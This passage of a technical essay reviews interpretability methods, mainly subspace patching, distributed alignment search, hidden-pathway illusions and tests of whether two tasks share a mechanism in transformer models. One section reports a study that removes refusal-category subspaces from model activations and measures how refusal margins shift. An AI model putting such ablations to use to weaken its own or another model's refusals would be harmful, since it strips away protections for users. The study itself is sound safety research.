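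The result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues leave the readable part shorter than a unit vector, but the original test patches the subspace it spans, which requires a unit vector. With a unit vector the output is 5 again, so $h_3$ passes. This weakens Wu and colleagues' point, although they say rescaling would strengthen it. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because its readable part points the same way. Without rescaling, this second direction gives 2.6, a better score than $h_3$ gets. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, although it is more informative in an MLP layer with 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions.

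Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The patch changed 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall sharply without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the other 0.495, moving the first to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. But GPT-2's odds are usually much higher, at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference substantially reduces them, to about 6 to 1. Even so, an experimenter who required high intervention accuracy would have rejected the direction.

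Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that changed single facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can produce the desired answer, and that the direction probably would not work for other facts.

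The two groups agree on the main measurement. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, intervention accuracy was 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP's hidden activations. The groups still disagree about whether an unused pathway is an illusion or a real part of the network's causal structure, and about how often a careful search would find such a pathway. Which description is right matters little when comparing two circuits, because a subspace that works only through an unused pathway does not show how either circuit normally passes information.

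### Masks over principal components

In the small network, every natural state lies along $(1,0,1)$, so this is the only principal component. A mask can either include it, which gives the complete counterfactual state $(5,0,5)$, or leave it out, so no mask can select $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$.

DAS can learn a mixture of two components even if it searches only within the span of the data. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one component and 1 along another, and later heads read only the second. If two runs differ by 10 along the first component and 0 along the second, patching the diagonal between the two components moves the activation by 5 along the second, which is five times its standard deviation. A mask that includes both components replaces each with its own counterfactual value, so the second doesn't change.

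This protection can be stated exactly. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be any direction that later components read, $\mathbf{c}_i$ the principal components, and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each. If the experimenter draws the two runs independently from the prompts that supplied the components, patching a selected set $S$ moves the state along $\mathbf{r}$ by a mean square of

$$2\sum_{i\in S}(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)^2\lambda_i,$$

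because principal components are uncorrelated. The sum over a subset cannot exceed the sum over all components, so no mask can move the state further along $\mathbf{r}$, on average, than a full-vector patch would. A direction that is dormant across these prompts therefore stays nearly still.

The guarantee weakens when the patched prompts differ from the prompts the components came from, as in the box study, where only the patched prompts had PUT sentences. The components may be correlated on the patched prompts, and a mask could replace one while leaving another that normally offsets it. The original and counterfactual prompts are also matched pairs rather than independent draws. A direction might vary with the objects' names across the dataset but be unaffected by position, and a patch could still make it depend on position.

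Limiting the candidates to high-variance components can also miss directions the model uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) had DAS avoid the leading components and the direction it would normally find. In Pythia-6.9B, with one leading component excluded, patches still succeeded 24 to 33 per cent of the time on average, depending on the task, and the successful ones showed no sign of an unusual pathway. With 32 excluded, the rate was 1 to 9 per cent. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the few directions with the most variance.

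### States outside the model's usual range

A subspace patch combines parts of two runs, so it can create a state that no text would produce. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing coordinates creates such a state for some pairs of natural states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. The proof also applies to a mask over principal components, because the mask replaces coordinates too.

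Suppose a model stores the positions "first", "second" and "third" at $(-1,1)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(1,1)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so they can be principal components. Patching only the first coordinate from "third" into "second" gives $(1,-2)$, which corresponds to no position. Suppose also that a later neuron is active only when the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 2.5. The three natural states have differences of at most 2 and leave it inactive, but the patched state has a difference of 3 and activates it. If this neuron favours the target word, training will reward a mask that includes only the first coordinate.

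Grant and colleagues call such a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway and harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. Activity outside the normal range may not matter if the goal is only to control the output, but it does matter if the goal is to explain how the model normally works. They also show that an unusual state can appear harmless in one context and change the output in another, so they recommend testing patches across contexts.

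To test whether searches use hidden pathways, Liu and Chen added 24 artificial pathways at a time to four models of up to seven billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. In one task, the models had to continue text such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four types of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful DAS patches on this task got more than half of their effect from the added pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was under 8 per cent in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

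Checking whether the patched state resembles natural states did not reliably distinguish misleading patches from genuine successes. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through an added pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

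They therefore tested later layers by forcing the MLP neurons there back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches, including DAS patches, relied substantially on neurons outside this range. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task looked suspicious when DAS had to avoid the leading component and its usual direction.

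These results suggest that hidden pathways are rare in ordinary experiments, but the test missed almost all the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unusual. It detected at most 2.6 per cent of these, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases that pushed individual neurons out of range. The test also covers only MLP neurons, so it would miss a misleading patch in the box task, where positional information acts through the queries of attention heads.

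Training can reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that pulls the patched state towards the average of natural states with the desired values. For the box task, these natural states could come from prompts where the phrase about Box 1 is in the counterfactual position. In a language model, a small weight on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on added pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent.

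### Nonlinear alignment

DAS rotates the activation space before patching. A nonlinear map is more flexible and might reveal information that does not lie along straight directions. But according to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm under certain assumptions.

Suppose a network adds two digits and has a different hidden state for each of the 100 possible pairs. A flexible map can give each state whatever coordinates the hypothesis requires. After the experimenter swaps a coordinate, the inverse map can return a hidden state that leads to the predicted answer. All the patches then succeed because the map has become a lookup table, so their success isn't evidence of how the network adds.

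The result applies to the nonlinear extensions of DAS in the 2025 shared task. It does not make ordinary subspace patching meaningless, because a linear subspace cannot memorise arbitrary assignments in this way.

### What patching one site can establish

Even a patch that uses the right directions may not show how those directions interact with other parts of the model. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this problem for two components, A and B, where A's output feeds B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the new value, and patching B leaves A at its original value, so neither experiment changes A while independently controlling B.

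Let $a$ and $b$ summarise the two outputs. Suppose that both are 0 in the original run and that B normally copies A, so $b = a$. The final output is $b$ under one hypothesis and $b + a(b-a)$ under a rival.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Output if $b$ | Output if $b + a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The extra term is zero whenever the experimenter patches only one component, so no amount of such data can distinguish the hypotheses.

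Kadu and colleagues calculate how much this leaves undetermined. A polynomial of degree three in two variables has ten coefficients. When the connection is linear, patching one component at a time constrains only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves three (30 per cent) free. With five variables, 40 of 56 (71.4 per cent) remain free.

Real connections are not exactly linear. In 185 runs on three language models, patching single sites could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, patching both sites together made the mean square of the interaction term predicted from the connection more than ten times larger.

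Kadu and colleagues also measured one interaction directly in GPT-2 small. They changed an inhibition head while controlling the output of a mover head, and tested whether the mover head's effect on the answer changed. The effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its usual size in the median run, and by similarly small amounts in a replication on 24 new prompts. Single-site measurements therefore seem reliable for this pair of heads, though they treat the result as exploratory.

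Their analysis covers whole outputs, so the percentages do not apply to subspaces, but the same limitation does. Patching only the final "the" in the box task cannot show whether that position's effect depends on a signal elsewhere. Testing this would require patching both places separately and then together.

### Controls

Patching random subspaces shows how much a patch achieves when its directions aren't specially chosen. These subspaces should have the same number of dimensions as the learned subspace and, as with the baselines for overlap, lie within the span of the data.

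Random patches can work surprisingly well. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han studied texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, belief, dream or other context. They patched the object's token in Qwen2.5-3B to make the model name the colour from the other context.

| Patched subspace | Model names the other colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
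| Difference between the averages for the two contexts | 58.3% |
| DAS, one direction | 88.3% |
| DAS, two directions | 96.7% |
| DAS, four directions | 100% |

The difference between averages did no better than a random direction, though without that control it would have seemed to work more often than not. Only the margin above 58.3 per cent counts as evidence for the learned subspaces.

One random vector is not enough for a baseline. When Steele and colleagues added vectors to the state instead of patching it, 20 random vectors of the same length had success rates from 16 to 58 per cent. The vector under test reached 48 per cent, so comparing it with only one random vector could have made it look either very effective or no better than random.

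A control subspace should also change the activation by as much as the learned subspace does. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected residual-stream states while models generated answers to tasks such as arithmetic and physical reasoning. They computed principal components of the pooled states and kept those that contributed at least 0.1 per cent of the retained variance in every task. Performance collapsed when they removed this small subspace during generation. Removing other subspaces of the same dimension, chosen so that the removed part of the activation had the same average squared length, left performance near its original level. The damage therefore depended on which directions they removed, not just on how much of the activation.

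Held-out inputs can also come from a different task. Shao and colleagues recomputed their subspace without the task they were testing, and removing it still hurt performance. But tests on held-out inputs cannot rule out a hidden pathway. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates because the same disconnected and dormant directions were available on those inputs.

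A stronger test checks a prediction that a merely flexible fit would be unlikely to satisfy. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose.

| Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changes | Chosen person changes |
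|---|---|---|
| Reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Chosen person | 32% | 100% |

If patching each subspace simply disrupted the object's token, both answers should have changed in both rows. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where patching the subspace for the reported colour also changed the person in 49 per cent of cases.

Steele and colleagues also trained eight-dimensional subspaces on one type of context and tested them on others, such as beliefs and past events. On a scale like normalised recovery, transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models, above their preset threshold of 0.7. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, a context not in the original set, in 81 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for random subspaces.

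Transfer of this kind makes overfitting unlikely, but two tasks could share a pathway that neither normally uses. Ruling this out requires evidence from unpatched runs, such as the finding that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 write along the residual-stream direction and the mover heads read it. In the box task, the equivalent check would test whether Group B normally writes positional information into the learned subspace and whether removing those contributions changes Group A's attention.

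## From a shared subspace to a shared mechanism

When one subspace affects two tasks, it is tempting to conclude that the model solves both tasks in the same way. The argument starts from three findings:

1. Patching subspace A changes the answers to task A as predicted.
2. Patching subspace A also changes the answers to task B.
3. Subspace A overlaps with the subspace found on task B by more than chance.

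It then draws three increasingly strong conclusions: the tasks share directions, the information in those directions, and a mechanism. A mechanism includes the components that write a value, what the value stands for, and what later components do with it.

The findings may be unsound, since a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and a weak baseline can make any overlap look impressive. Even if all three findings hold, each conclusion needs further evidence.

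### Shared and private directions

The first two findings concern subspace A as a whole. Some of its directions could affect task A and others task B, while the directions it shares with the other subspace affect neither. To rule this out, the experimenter has to test the shared directions on their own.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* does this for five categories of requests that a model should refuse, including harmful, sexual and deceptive ones. The researchers ran each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. They took the two leading principal components of the differences between the two runs as the category's subspace. They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured how the refusal margin changed on requests from every category. The refusal margin is the log probability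 of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

Before measuring overlap, they also removed two directions that track the refusal decision in all categories, because these made every pair of categories look alike. The table gives the remaining overlap as a mean squared projection, averaged over the last 12 layers. The middle column shows how closely a category's subspace at the eighth layer from the end matched a second estimate of it from resampled prompts.

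| Model | Overlap between categories | Overlap of a category with itself | Rank correlation between overlap and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

All these overlaps are hundreds of times higher than the roughly 0.0005 expected for random subspaces. But in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two different categories overlap about as much as two estimates of the same category, so the measure barely distinguishes one category from another.

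Overlap also predicted the size of the effects only weakly, and it cannot predict which direction has the larger effect, because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. The effects were often lopsided. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on sexual and harmful requests, but removing the subspaces for those requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

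The researchers attribute this to how close each subspace lies to the directions that track the decision. They found strong effects mainly where the overlap was high and the angle to those directions was small. The evidence is mixed, because in one of their analyses of larger models, stronger effects went with larger angles. They excluded the decision signal when they measured overlap, but the subspaces they removed still contained it, so part of each effect may come from deleting that signal.

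To separate shared from private directions, the researchers used the pairs of unit vectors $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$, one from each subspace, that form the principal angles. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.5, and used the direction halfway between the two vectors:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \frac{\mathbf{p}_i+\mathbf{q}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{p}_i+\mathbf{q}_i\rVert}.$$

A category's private directions are what remains of its subspace after projecting out every $\mathbf{s}_i$.

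Deceptive and sexual requests had one shared direction in Llama-3-8B. Removing it raised the refusal margin by about 0.9 for both categories. Removing the private directions for deceptive requests raised it by about 0.3, and removing those for sexual requests raised it by about 2.7. The largest effect thus came from private directions. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the private directions for deceptive requests lowered the margin by more than 4, while removing those for harmful requests lowered it by at most 0.3.

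This way of splitting the subspaces fails when every pair counts as shared. Projecting out $\mathbf{s}_i$ leaves $(\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{q}_i)/2$ of $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $-(\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{q}_i)/2$ of $\mathbf{q}_i$, which lie along the same line, so the two "private" subspaces are identical. Both pairs counted as shared for deceptive and harmful requests in Llama-3-8B, which explains why the two categories' private directions had nearly the same effects (1.68 and 2.30 for one, 1.67 and 2.27 for the other).

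Masks over the same list of components avoid this problem, because each component is either in both masks or in only one. In the box study, an experimenter could patch only the components in both masks, then only those unique to each mask. If the shared components transferred both positions and the others transferred neither, the two tasks would share the directions responsible for the transfer.

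### What the shared directions carry

Two tasks can depend on the same direction but use it for different information. For example, a direction could encode an item's position in one task and whether a noun is plural in another. Patching values along the direction between inputs of the same task would not reveal the difference, but patching them from one task into the other could.

The information at one token can also change from one layer to the next. In the stories about drinks, the token held a pointer in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. For reflexive retrieval, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to determine whether a patch transferred a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself, because either would make the model answer "pie".

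They therefore used a counterfactual in which Ann loves cod, while the original text did not mention cod. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to retrieve there, but the answer "cod" could still reach the output. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make Gemma-2-2B answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The later result also rules out that the model suppresses words missing from the text.

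The patches at both layers looked alike with the earlier counterfactual, whose answer did appear in the original text. Those patches replaced the whole vector, but patching a subspace can be misleading in the same way. The same directions might hold a pointer in one task and a finished answer in the other, or the same variable at different layers. To show that the information matches, the experimenter needs to test both tasks at the same layer with counterfactuals that distinguish these possibilities.

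### One shared signal among several

Suppose that two tasks do use the same directions for the same information. They may still combine it with different signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much each of their three kinds of retrieval contributes: positional, lexical (through the word in the question) and reflexive (through a pointer to the answer). They modelled the logit of the item in group $i$ as

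$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals point to after a patch, and the weights $w$ set how strongly each signal counts. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also favours neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The other two terms each favour a single group.

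They fitted this formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers on texts with 20 groups of three items. They then compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities on combinations of positions left out of the fitting. The score in the table is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

| Signals in the formula | Question asks for the first item in a group | Second item | Third item |
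|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Questions about the first and third items depend about equally on position, but answering those about the first also requires the reflexive signal, and answering those about the third requires the lexical signal. A patch that replaced only the positional signal could therefore work on both kinds of question, and the two subspaces could overlap almost completely, even though the model answers the questions in slightly different ways.

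The signals also affect one another. The lexical signal has a stronger effect when it points near the positional one and a weaker effect when it points near the reflexive one. So the same positional patch could have different effects in two tasks because of signals the patch does not change.

The balance also changes with the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Two tasks that look alike on short prompts may therefore differ on long ones.

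An experimenter can check for such differences by patching the other signals too and measuring how much of each task's behaviour the shared signal explains. In this study, position alone explained the answers less well than assuming every group was equally likely, even though patching position could clearly change them.

### Tasks that share most of their heads

Researchers can also compare tasks by the heads a model uses for each. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for the task with Mary and John and one for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the coloured objects task gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

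They used path patching and kept the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.78. Four heads were only in the name circuit and three were only in the colour circuit, so the overlap coefficient would be higher, at 25/28, or 0.89.

In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads later copy the answer. In between, the name task uses inhibition heads to rule out the repeated name, while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads to bring information about the object in the question to the final token. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to random guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about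 50 per cent.

Although the model used most of the same heads for both tasks, it always preferred the correct name but chose the wrong colour about half the time. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt even slightly improved the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. The rise alone proves little, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads, which the researchers had not changed directly, is more informative. These heads attended less to the wrong colours,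 and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled.

The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works in both tasks, but in the colour task the model does not supply it with a useful signal. Counting shared heads would not reveal this difference, which accounts for most of the errors.

### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Low overlap in components can be just as misleading. Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits for text and image tasks. The circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components on average, yet swapping parts between them failed only for the parts that process the data.

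Such a swap changes which components the experimenter leaves running, but the new components still compute their values from the current prompt. A successful swap therefore shows that they can do the work of the components they replace, but not that the model normally relies on them for it.

The models were also less accurate on images than on text. Nikankin and colleagues traced part of this gap to the image activations, which become more like those for the matching text in later layers, after the model has already used them to process the question. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best choice of layers for each task, but the same treatment usually helped less on text. The two formats thus seem to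 share the later steps, while part of the accuracy gap comes from how the data reach those steps.

Circuits can also differ because the search for them is unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words. Each prompt contained a random sequence of words followed by a repeat of its beginning, and the model had to supply the next word of the sequence. They divided the words into four frequency bands and added a control condition with words from the whole range. For each condition in each of five Pythia models, they ran three automated searches, which remove connections between components if doing so barely changes the output. This gave 75 circuits.

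In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between two circuits for the same band and 0.366 between two circuits for different bands. Frequency made a small but measurable difference, while repeating the search on new examples changed most of the connections.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In all five models, the added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own, which would not be expected if they were specialised for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97 per cent. Inserting the final token's activation from one band into a run on another also worked as well as inserting it within a band.

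Tests like these are convincing only if they can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations had shown that the rules depended on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the ratio averaged −0.06. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule.

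The study also shows that testing whole components can exaggerate similarity. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections their search found, the accuracy of the common core rose by 0.22 to 0.85. The head swaps in the box study also kept whole heads, so they may have succeeded partly through connections that belong to neither circuit.

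However, Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests cannot detect differences within a connection, so they would miss a case where rare and common words use different directions of the same connection. They acknowledge this limit and cite Franco and colleagues' finding that a mover head can receive different signals on different prompt templates while still copying the name. Tests of components and tests of subspaces therefore complement each other.

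### Different writers, common readers

The hardest case for the argument is one where one set of heads writes the described object's position, a separate set writes the added object's position along the same directions, and the same later heads read both. Every finding about the subspace would still be correct, and values inserted from one task would still work in the other.

The later heads would treat both positions alike, so the retrieval step would be the same. But disabling one set of writers would affect only one kind of object. Tang and colleagues likewise describe the box circuits as a similar overall mechanism with different implementations.

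Conversely, one signal can lead to different later steps. In Feucht and colleagues' study, sums and questions about months shared an addition step, but only the month questions needed a further step to turn 14 into February.

To justify the claim that two tasks use the same mechanism, four things need to match:

| What must match | How to test it | What a mismatch would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Remove each head's contribution to the shared directions, separately and in groups | The tasks produce the signal differently |
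| Readers | Keep the shared directions out of each later head's queries, keys or values | The tasks use the signal differently |
| Variable | Insert values from one task into the other, with counterfactuals that separate the possible meanings | The same directions carry different information |
| Errors | Predict which prompts will fail and what the wrong answers will be, then check both tasks | Another signal or step affects at least one task |

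Two tasks should count as having the same writers if their lists of writers differ no more than the lists from repeated searches on one task, and if removing the same heads harms both tasks. Removing heads in groups matters because a model may have spare writers, which would hide the effect of removing just one.

Errors can help identify a model's mechanism because different mechanisms can produce the same correct answers. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the jar for suppression everywhere, instead of updating the contents of Box 2. This mark should make the model less likely to name a jar even when another box still contains one. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of failure, then confirmed them in the model's answers.

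A shared positional mechanism in the box task would lead to a similar prediction. If the positional signal becomes blurred, the model should output neighbouring objects by mistake, both in the description and among the PUT sentences. Testing this would require prompts with many PUT sentences. Finding that both tasks become harder as the prompt gets longer would not be enough, since almost any mechanism could fail in that way.

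If all four match, we can reasonably say that the tasks use the same mechanism on prompts like those tested. If everything matches except the writers, and the errors differ only where the writers fail, the tasks share a retrieval step. If only the variable and its directions match, the tasks share a code, but the model may produce and use it differently in each task.
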